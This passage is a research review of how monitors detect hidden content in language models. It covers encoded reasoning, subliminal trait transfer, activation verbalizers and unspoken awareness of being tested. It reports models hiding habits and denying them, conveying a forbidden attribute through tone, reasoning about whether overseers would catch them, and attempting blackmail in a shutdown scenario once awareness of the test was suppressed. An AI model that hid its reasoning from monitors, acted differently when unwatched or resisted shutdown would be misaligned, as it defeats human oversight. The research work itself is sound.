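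To check the measure on texts known to contain a code, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model had a small set of private code words, another had a larger set, and a third had none. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the third model read the reasoning of the model with the larger set, and about zero when each model read its own reasoning.

The gap differed even when the number of unfamiliar words was the same. The model with the smaller set had two words to guess when it read texts by the model with the larger set, and the gap was 0.29. The model with no code also had two words to guess when it read texts that used the smaller set, but the gap was 0.70. Familiarity with one code apparently helped with the other.

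Giving the outsider more time to think also reduced the gap, because it often worked out what the code words meant. A reader that can reason for a few thousand tokens can therefore understand a text that it couldn't decode if it had to answer immediately.

The result also depends on what the readers look for. In another test, the researchers disguised the words in solutions to mathematics problems but left the numbers readable. The outsider could still use the solutions to get the right answer, so the gap on that task was near zero. But it could no longer reliably find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested, and there the gap was large. A monitor that checked only whether the texts helped with the mathematics would have passed texts that hid these remarks, which matter more for monitoring.

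The method avoids rewording and retraining, but it needs a suitable outsider. When Anwar and colleagues used a weaker one, it sometimes gained more from a readable text than the writer did, because it had started out worse at the task. This made the gap negative. The gap could also wrongly suggest a code if the writer is much better at mathematics and so gains more than the outsider from a difficult argument that contains no code. For the most capable models, a trusted outsider of equal ability may be hard to find.

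A gap of zero also doesn't guarantee that a person would notice the signal. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the data, the right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the model was not allowed to mention in the summary. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. An outside model could use that tone equally well, and both reached 88% accuracy, so the measure correctly showed no private code. A human reader who took the summaries at face value might still miss why one applicant sounded more promising than another.

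### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The strongest evidence that text can carry something people don't notice comes from training one model on another's output. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

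A person looking at the numbers would find nothing about cats. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of some number from 10% to 10.2%. Someone who knew the normal rate would need about 90,000 chances for that number to appear before the shift stood out clearly from random variation. But the instruction may shift the probabilities of many numbers, and training can add up these tiny shifts.

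The numbers carry a statistical trace of the teacher's preference for cats, not encoded reasoning. The teacher didn't need the numbers to retain that preference, because it was in its instructions. The student didn't decode the numbers as it read them. It acquired the preference when training changed its weights to make its output resemble the teacher's. The experiment shows that wording can contain information about the model that wrote it, but not that a model can read such information in its own text and use it two paragraphs later.

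The information was already in the teacher's full prefix, which included the sentence about cats. The researchers left that sentence out of the training data, so a student, like a human reader, saw only part of the text that had produced the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that it persisted with a Qwen3-30B teacher and a Llama 3.3 70B student. They instructed the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, then had it answer ordinary chat questions and solve olympiad mathematics problems. They removed every answer that named the animal or used one of 20 related words, along with any that another model flagged. After training on the rest, the student still named the teacher's animal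 34% of the time.

They then reworded the training data in three ways, using the student model to do the rewording:

| Training data | Student names the animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 77% |
| Questions reworded, answers unchanged | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Each answer reworded in one pass | 5% | 53% |

Rewording the answers removes much of whatever carries the preference. The most thorough method had a serious drawback, because the student tended to shorten long solutions and lost useful reasoning along with the trace. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect in the last row comes from new wording and how much comes from having less text.

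In the second row, rewording only the questions lowered the preference by 12 points. This drop is harder to explain as a signal in the answers' wording, because the answers were the same. Perhaps part of the trace lies in how a particular answer fits a particular question, so that changing either weakens the trace.

Training repeatedly on fewer examples worked better than rewording. When the student saw 1,000 answers 16 times each, instead of 16,000 answers once, the preference fell to 2% with no loss in mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues are unsure why. One explanation is that each answer contains only a faint trace of the preference, which is hard to learn from a small sample, but states its mathematics openly.

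An animal's name is simple to pass on, and the student may have learned only that the word was important. Prasanna and colleagues also tried more complicated traits. As teachers, they used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had given each version a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in political discussions, and had trained it to deny the habit. When asked directly, these teachers admitted their habits 22% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' answers to everyday questions admitted them 65% of the time at their peak.

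In that experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens as well as from the text, so they had information that a reader of the text would not. The researchers therefore ran another test with text alone. The students admitted the habits less often than before, but removing every answer that visibly showed a habit made no significant difference. What they learned came mostly from answers in which the checking model found no sign of a habit.

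A close relationship between the models mattered much more here than it had for animals. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with a different base, reached only 18% after training on the same data. Llama 3.1 70B, which shares its base with the teachers but had different later training, reached 63%.

The effect may depend on LoRA, a method that trains only a small adapter, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* indicates. Prasanna and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results can't show whether the effect occurs without it.

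### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

Encoded reasoning requires more than passing on a trait or a message, because the model has to read its own signals and calculate with them. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models readily learned to hide a message the researchers gave them, and to reason in an unreadable format that was not disguised as ordinary text. It was much harder for the models to combine these abilities and carry out a calculation inside text that appeared to be about something else.

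Models typically recorded the early steps of the hidden calculation correctly but did no better than chance on the later ones. Schulz and colleagues think this is because the models worked out the first steps internally and only wrote them down, as they would any other message. To get the later steps right, they would have had to read each recorded result and use it to work out the next.

This gives some reassurance about current models, and Schulz and colleagues state that nobody has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a model released to the public. But they also found that when the visible task left many arbitrary choices open, some models learned to hide a calculation and use the hidden results. Showing that a model can pass secret messages is therefore poor evidence that it can reason in secret, and a model that fails to do so during one kind of visible task may still succeed during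 another.

### The strange vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the best-known case of a model whose reasoning looks like a private language. It used ordinary words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" where they made no apparent sense. Schulz calls this a distinct dialect and an example of linguistic drift. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage and say it is unclear whether the words are harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

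OpenAI has published similar passages from an experimental model. In one, the model, told not to write code, reasons about whether anyone would find out if it did. It writes that its overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation", and elsewhere it uses "parted of" instead of "part of". The odd words make the passage awkward to read but hide very little, since a reader can still see that the model is considering whether it would get caught.

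According to figures quoted in a discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. This shows that the model's word use had changed a great deal, but frequency alone doesn't show that a word means anything. A word that a model writes at regular intervals, whatever it is working on, carries no information about the problem. To carry content, the word would have to appear more often in some states of the calculation than in others.

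*The unintelligibility is ours* also reports that the odd words were more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in tests designed to reveal scheming. This counts against the idea that o3 used them mainly to hide bad intentions, but it doesn't show which other explanation is right. The words might be a shorthand that helps with hard problems, a verbal habit that training happened to reinforce and that builds up in long texts, or filler tokens.

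Someone with access to the model could test these explanations separately. If deleting the odd words left accuracy unchanged, they would probably be just a habit. If deleting them lowered accuracy but replacing them with dots restored it, the benefit would come from the extra positions. If swapping one odd word for another lowered accuracy, the choice of word would seem to carry something the model uses, and testing other models on the same text could show whether they can use it too. Each of these changes also gives the model text it would not have written, and Claude lost accuracy just from having to divide its thoughts into blocks. The researchers would therefore need to make similar changes to ordinary words and check whether those lowered accuracy as much.

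## What can activations reveal that the text does not state?

A model's activations can reveal results it computed but didn't write down, information training stored in its weights, and the content of tokens the software has since deleted. This is consistent with the proof that the tokens and weights determine the cache. The proof rules out only facts that could differ between two runs with the same full prefix and weights.

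### Four kinds of unstated content

Researchers who report that activations contain something the text does not state may mean any of these:

| Kind of content | Example | Who could find it without the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the text | A passage is in Spanish, though it never mentions the language | A careful reader |
| Computed by the model from the text | The 21 and 42 on the way to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 | Anyone can do the sum, but only someone with the weights can check whether the model did it this way |
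| Stored in the weights | The favourite sport of a fictional person from the training data | Someone with the weights or the training data |
| Taken from tokens the observer did not see | The passcode from the deleted block in MEMENTO | Someone with the full transcript |

In each case the full prefix and the weights determine the fact, so a rebuilt cache would contain it again. The first two rows overlap, since recognising Spanish is also a computation. They differ in whether the researcher is making a claim about the passage, such as "this passage is in Spanish", or about the model, such as "the model reached 49 by way of 42".

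Suppose two people send a model exactly the same message, and only one of them is left-handed. The model's activations are identical in both cases, so the proof rules out using them to tell which person is left-handed. If 10% of the people who would send that message are left-handed, no method of reading the activations can do better than estimating a 10% chance that the sender is left-handed.

Most people who monitor a model's reasoning have the text but not the weights, so activations can give them new information. This does not contradict the proof. It is harder to show that a particular reading came from the model's activations and not from the tool used to read them.

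### Turning activations into sentences

A verbalizer is a language model that describes in words the activations of another model, called the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two verbalization methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025).

Patchscopes needs no training. It replaces a vector in the verbalizer's run with the target's vector at one token, while the verbalizer completes a phrase such as "The official currency of x". The researchers tried this at every layer of the verbalizer and counted a question as correct if any of the answers contained the right word. The other method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), takes the vectors at all the tokens from one layer of the target, feeds them to a verbalizer trained on questions about activations, and gets one answer.

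Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by black-box methods such as prompting. They worry that a verbalizer may draw on its own knowledge instead of the target model's internal states. For example, the target is given the text "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the verbalizer outputs that the dish comes from Spain. The target may have retrieved "Spain" and the verbalizer decoded it from the internal states, or the verbalizer may have detected only the word "paella" and supplied the country itself.

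### The same questions without activations

To test whether earlier benchmarks could distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues gave a model the input text and the question but no activations. The benchmark had six tasks, such as naming a country's currency or the company behind a product. The target model, the verbalizer and the text-only reader were all versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

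| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

On average, the activations added nothing, but the results varied by task. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the text-only reader on the two tasks about athletes (66% against 59%, and 84% against 76%) and significantly worse on the origin of foods (45% against 58%). The Patchscopes figures also depend heavily on how the evaluation is run. Running it in sequence instead of on parallel processors raised the Patchscopes average with Llama from 38% to 49%.

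A text-only reader can match a verbalizer even if the verbalizer doesn't answer by recovering the text from the activations. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for the verbalizer to answer from it. They trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input from the target's activations at layer 15, then tested it on the benchmark's sentences. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share and gives identical texts a score of 100.

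Reconstructions from the vectors of all the tokens in a layer scored 95.5, and "Released in the United States on May 2, 2003" came back word for word. Reconstructions from a single vector scored at most 13.3. They kept the general structure of the sentence but lost details such as the date, which came back as September 23, 2003.

Llama then answered the benchmark's questions from the reconstructed text alone and averaged 64% across the six tasks, the same as LIT. (The paper states that this approach always beat reading the activations from that layer, but in its results LIT scored higher on both athlete tasks.) LIT could therefore get its score by recovering the text internally, so the score is not evidence of anything more, although this does not prove that LIT works that way.

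### Facts that only the target has learned

A better test needs facts that the target has learned but the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They wrote about 36,000 biographies and interviews and fine-tuned a target on them. They then prompted the target with "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer had to supply that person's details.

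They made three versions of this world. In the plausible one, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled one he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the Llama scores for naming the country:

| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible details | 36% | 17% | 72% |
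| Shuffled details | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled result undermines the 72%. LIT's answers about the shuffled target matched the original, plausible countries 94% of the time. It was guessing nationality from names, and the target's actual training made almost no difference.

In the fantasy world, both methods scored zero on all six details, although the target had learned them reasonably well. When completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it was 86% accurate for countries and between 50% and 92% accurate across all six details.

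Perhaps the verbalizer failed because it had not been trained on words like "Veloria". So Li and colleagues fine-tuned a verbalizer on 160 people from a larger fantasy world of 200 and tested it on the other 40. LIT now scored between 15% and 33%, depending on the detail. With a target that had not been trained on the fantasy world, LIT scored between 12% and 45%. This target had no information about the people, so the correct answers must have come from the verbalizer.

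This is strong evidence against the benchmarks and against naive trust in these two methods, but weaker evidence about what activations contain. Nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" specifically prompts the target to retrieve a favourite board game, so the fact may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations that the verbalizer received. A simple linear probe on the target's layer 15 scored between 18% and 38% in the larger fantasy world, where each detail had at most ten possible values. That hints at some readable information in the activations, though a test on 40 people can't establish much.

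The fantasy test also departs from the paper's definition of "privileged". Anyone who can prompt the target can ask it where Gravos Brixuna is from, so the fact is not strictly privileged. It is unavailable only to someone who has just the input text.

### Secret words in the weights

Later work found cases in which verbalizers report information stored only in the weights. It used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four activation oracles on this task. Activation oracles are verbalizers trained on a wide range of questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced tests for them that require information absent from the input text.

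A newer design drops the questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average squared error

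$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. For the Claude models they studied, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nobody has to supply correct answers, so the method can in principle describe things that researchers didn't think to ask about.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers of this type to three secret-word models made from the same base model. The verbalizer was trained only on the base model, and the chat format and user message were identical for all three models, yet it gave a different answer for each. A verbalizer that was only rewriting the input text could not have told the models apart.

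The result fits the proof because the three models had different weights. It also partly answers Li and colleagues' worry, because the verbalizer was not trained on the fine-tuned models. But unlike "Zephyrball", the words in such experiments are ordinary words already in the verbalizer's vocabulary.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The strongest evidence about unwritten computation comes from a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens. Before it scores the tokens, the new lens corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to a vector:

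$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the last layer's vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. The matrix $W_U$ turns a final vector into a score for each token. These scores rank the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

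Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Next, the researchers altered the activations. Each word has its own direction $v$ in the lens. They measured how much of the activation lay along "spider" and along "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest alone:

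$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [v_{\text{spider}}\;\; v_{\text{ant}}], \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would then have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The prompt was unchanged, but the model's top answer became "6".

Across 50 prompts with an unwritten intermediate step, such swaps made the predicted new answer rank first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

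The "ant" direction might already include a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers ("8" for "6") and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model determines the animal before the number of legs.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the same way in several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language or continent depending on the question. This weakens the objection, because a single hidden answer could not produce these different responses. The effect was less reliable across a wider range of concepts, with 76 of 192 swaps succeeding at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

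A person who reads the spider prompt will also think of a spider, so we hardly need the activations to find that word. The experiment shows that this model gets to "8" at least partly through a representation that also works for ants, rather than only through a memorised association between webs, legs and the number.

The paper also shows that a model can use a concept the lens reads for one task but not for another. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens displayed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and made it say "Bonjour" when asked for the local greeting, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

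A blank lens reading also does not show that the information is missing. The model could break lines of text at the right width even though no numbers appeared in the lens, but numbers did appear in response to a question about the length of a line. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and some computations evidently do not use the directions it measures.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

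The most important claim about unstated content is that models recognise safety tests without saying so. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test could behave worse in real use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of that model, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and says the model does not always verbalise either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on estimating how much goes unverbalised.

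Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one way to measure whether Opus 4.6 is aware of being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. Their verbalizer described the activation at each token, and another language model graded whether the description referred to a test or benchmark. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions was graded positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

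Anthropic's summary of the results gives a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The rule of one positive in 50 is sensitive to mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, independently each time, it would mark

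$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

of transcripts as aware when none was. Agreement on 97% of 186 descriptions cannot rule out an error rate that small. The real conversations are therefore the essential comparison. A rate under 1% there means that false positives on ordinary text must be rarer than about one description in 5,000. They may still be more common on text that resembles a benchmark. The researchers also examined 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude's coding tool and found two positives, both conversations about designing evaluations. In those cases the method had picked up the topic of the text, not a suspicion about the situation.

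Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether their measure changed when it should. It fell when they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the measure reflects the model's belief or just the text, because any reader would find the rewritten scenarios less suspicious. They also steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure moved as predicted, which the text can't explain because the change was made to the activations.

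*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tested whether such awareness affects behaviour. In the scenario, an assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 explicitly remarked in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180. The researchers then removed 28 directions from its activations, for tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The remarks fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

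So the representations of artificiality had helped keep the model from blackmail, though in most runs it still declined on ethical grounds. The experiment began with a model that usually announced its suspicion, so it does not directly measure the effect of unspoken suspicion. An intervention can change what a model says more than what it represents. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports Anthropic's finding that steering that model reduced its spoken awareness but had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

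### Controls for a claim about unstated content

Suppose a company reports that activations show its model suspected it was being tested, although the transcript never mentions a test. Several explanations would fit this finding, and each needs its own check.

The text alone may be enough to show that a scenario is a test. To check, a capable model should read the transcript, with time to reason, and judge whether it looks like a test. It should do this once with the text that the monitor saw and once with the full prefix, including the system prompt and any deleted reasoning. If it succeeds only with the full prefix, the activations were carrying information from tokens that the monitor lacked. If it succeeds with the visible text, the activations add nothing about whether the scenario is a test, but they may still show that the monitored model noticed. That claim is more important, and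 a text-only reader cannot confirm or refute it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on the tasks they used to track their verbalizer's progress.

The same text should also go through a model with different weights. A reading that stays the same probably comes from the text or the verbalizer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran this check on secret-word models by counting how often the description of one model named another model's word. Such errors were rare for most words, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word, so a correct "book" was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The second model should be a fine-tuned relative of the first, since verbalizers can fail on a model simply because it is unfamiliar.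 When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama's activations, LIT scored 20% or less on every task.

To show that the model uses the content, researchers have to change it while keeping the text fixed. The result should change in the way the concept predicts, since damage alone can also change an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the verbalizer's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. The edit changed the described incentive without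 naming a new answer, so it could not simply have pushed the model towards a particular number.

Finally, the verbalizer may have worked out the answer by itself. One can test for this by giving it activations from a target that lacks the relevant knowledge, as in the fantasy world, or from an unrelated prompt. The wording of the question also needs checking. Li and colleagues gave a verbalizer activations from a text about a New Zealand coin, along with a prompt stating that the currency must be the shekel. Its answer was that the currency was "indeed the Shekel".

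Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that when activation oracles stated their confidence as a number, the number was not a useful signal of whether their answers were right. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated guide. Scoring a list of candidate answers worked even better when an auditor could write such a list.

Fluent descriptions need particular care because they can fit an activation in general but get the detail that matters wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of one released model as a judge. It ranked the description of the right activation above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That is about 1.5 standard errors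 above the 50% expected by chance (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 points).

That test assumed the verbalizer's original description was true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions often contain false claims about the text. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have compared one false claim with another, which would pull the score towards 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several tokens are more reliable than claims that appear once. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which can be verified against the text. A claim that the model suspected it was being tested can't be verified this way, so the evidence for it has to come from the other checks.
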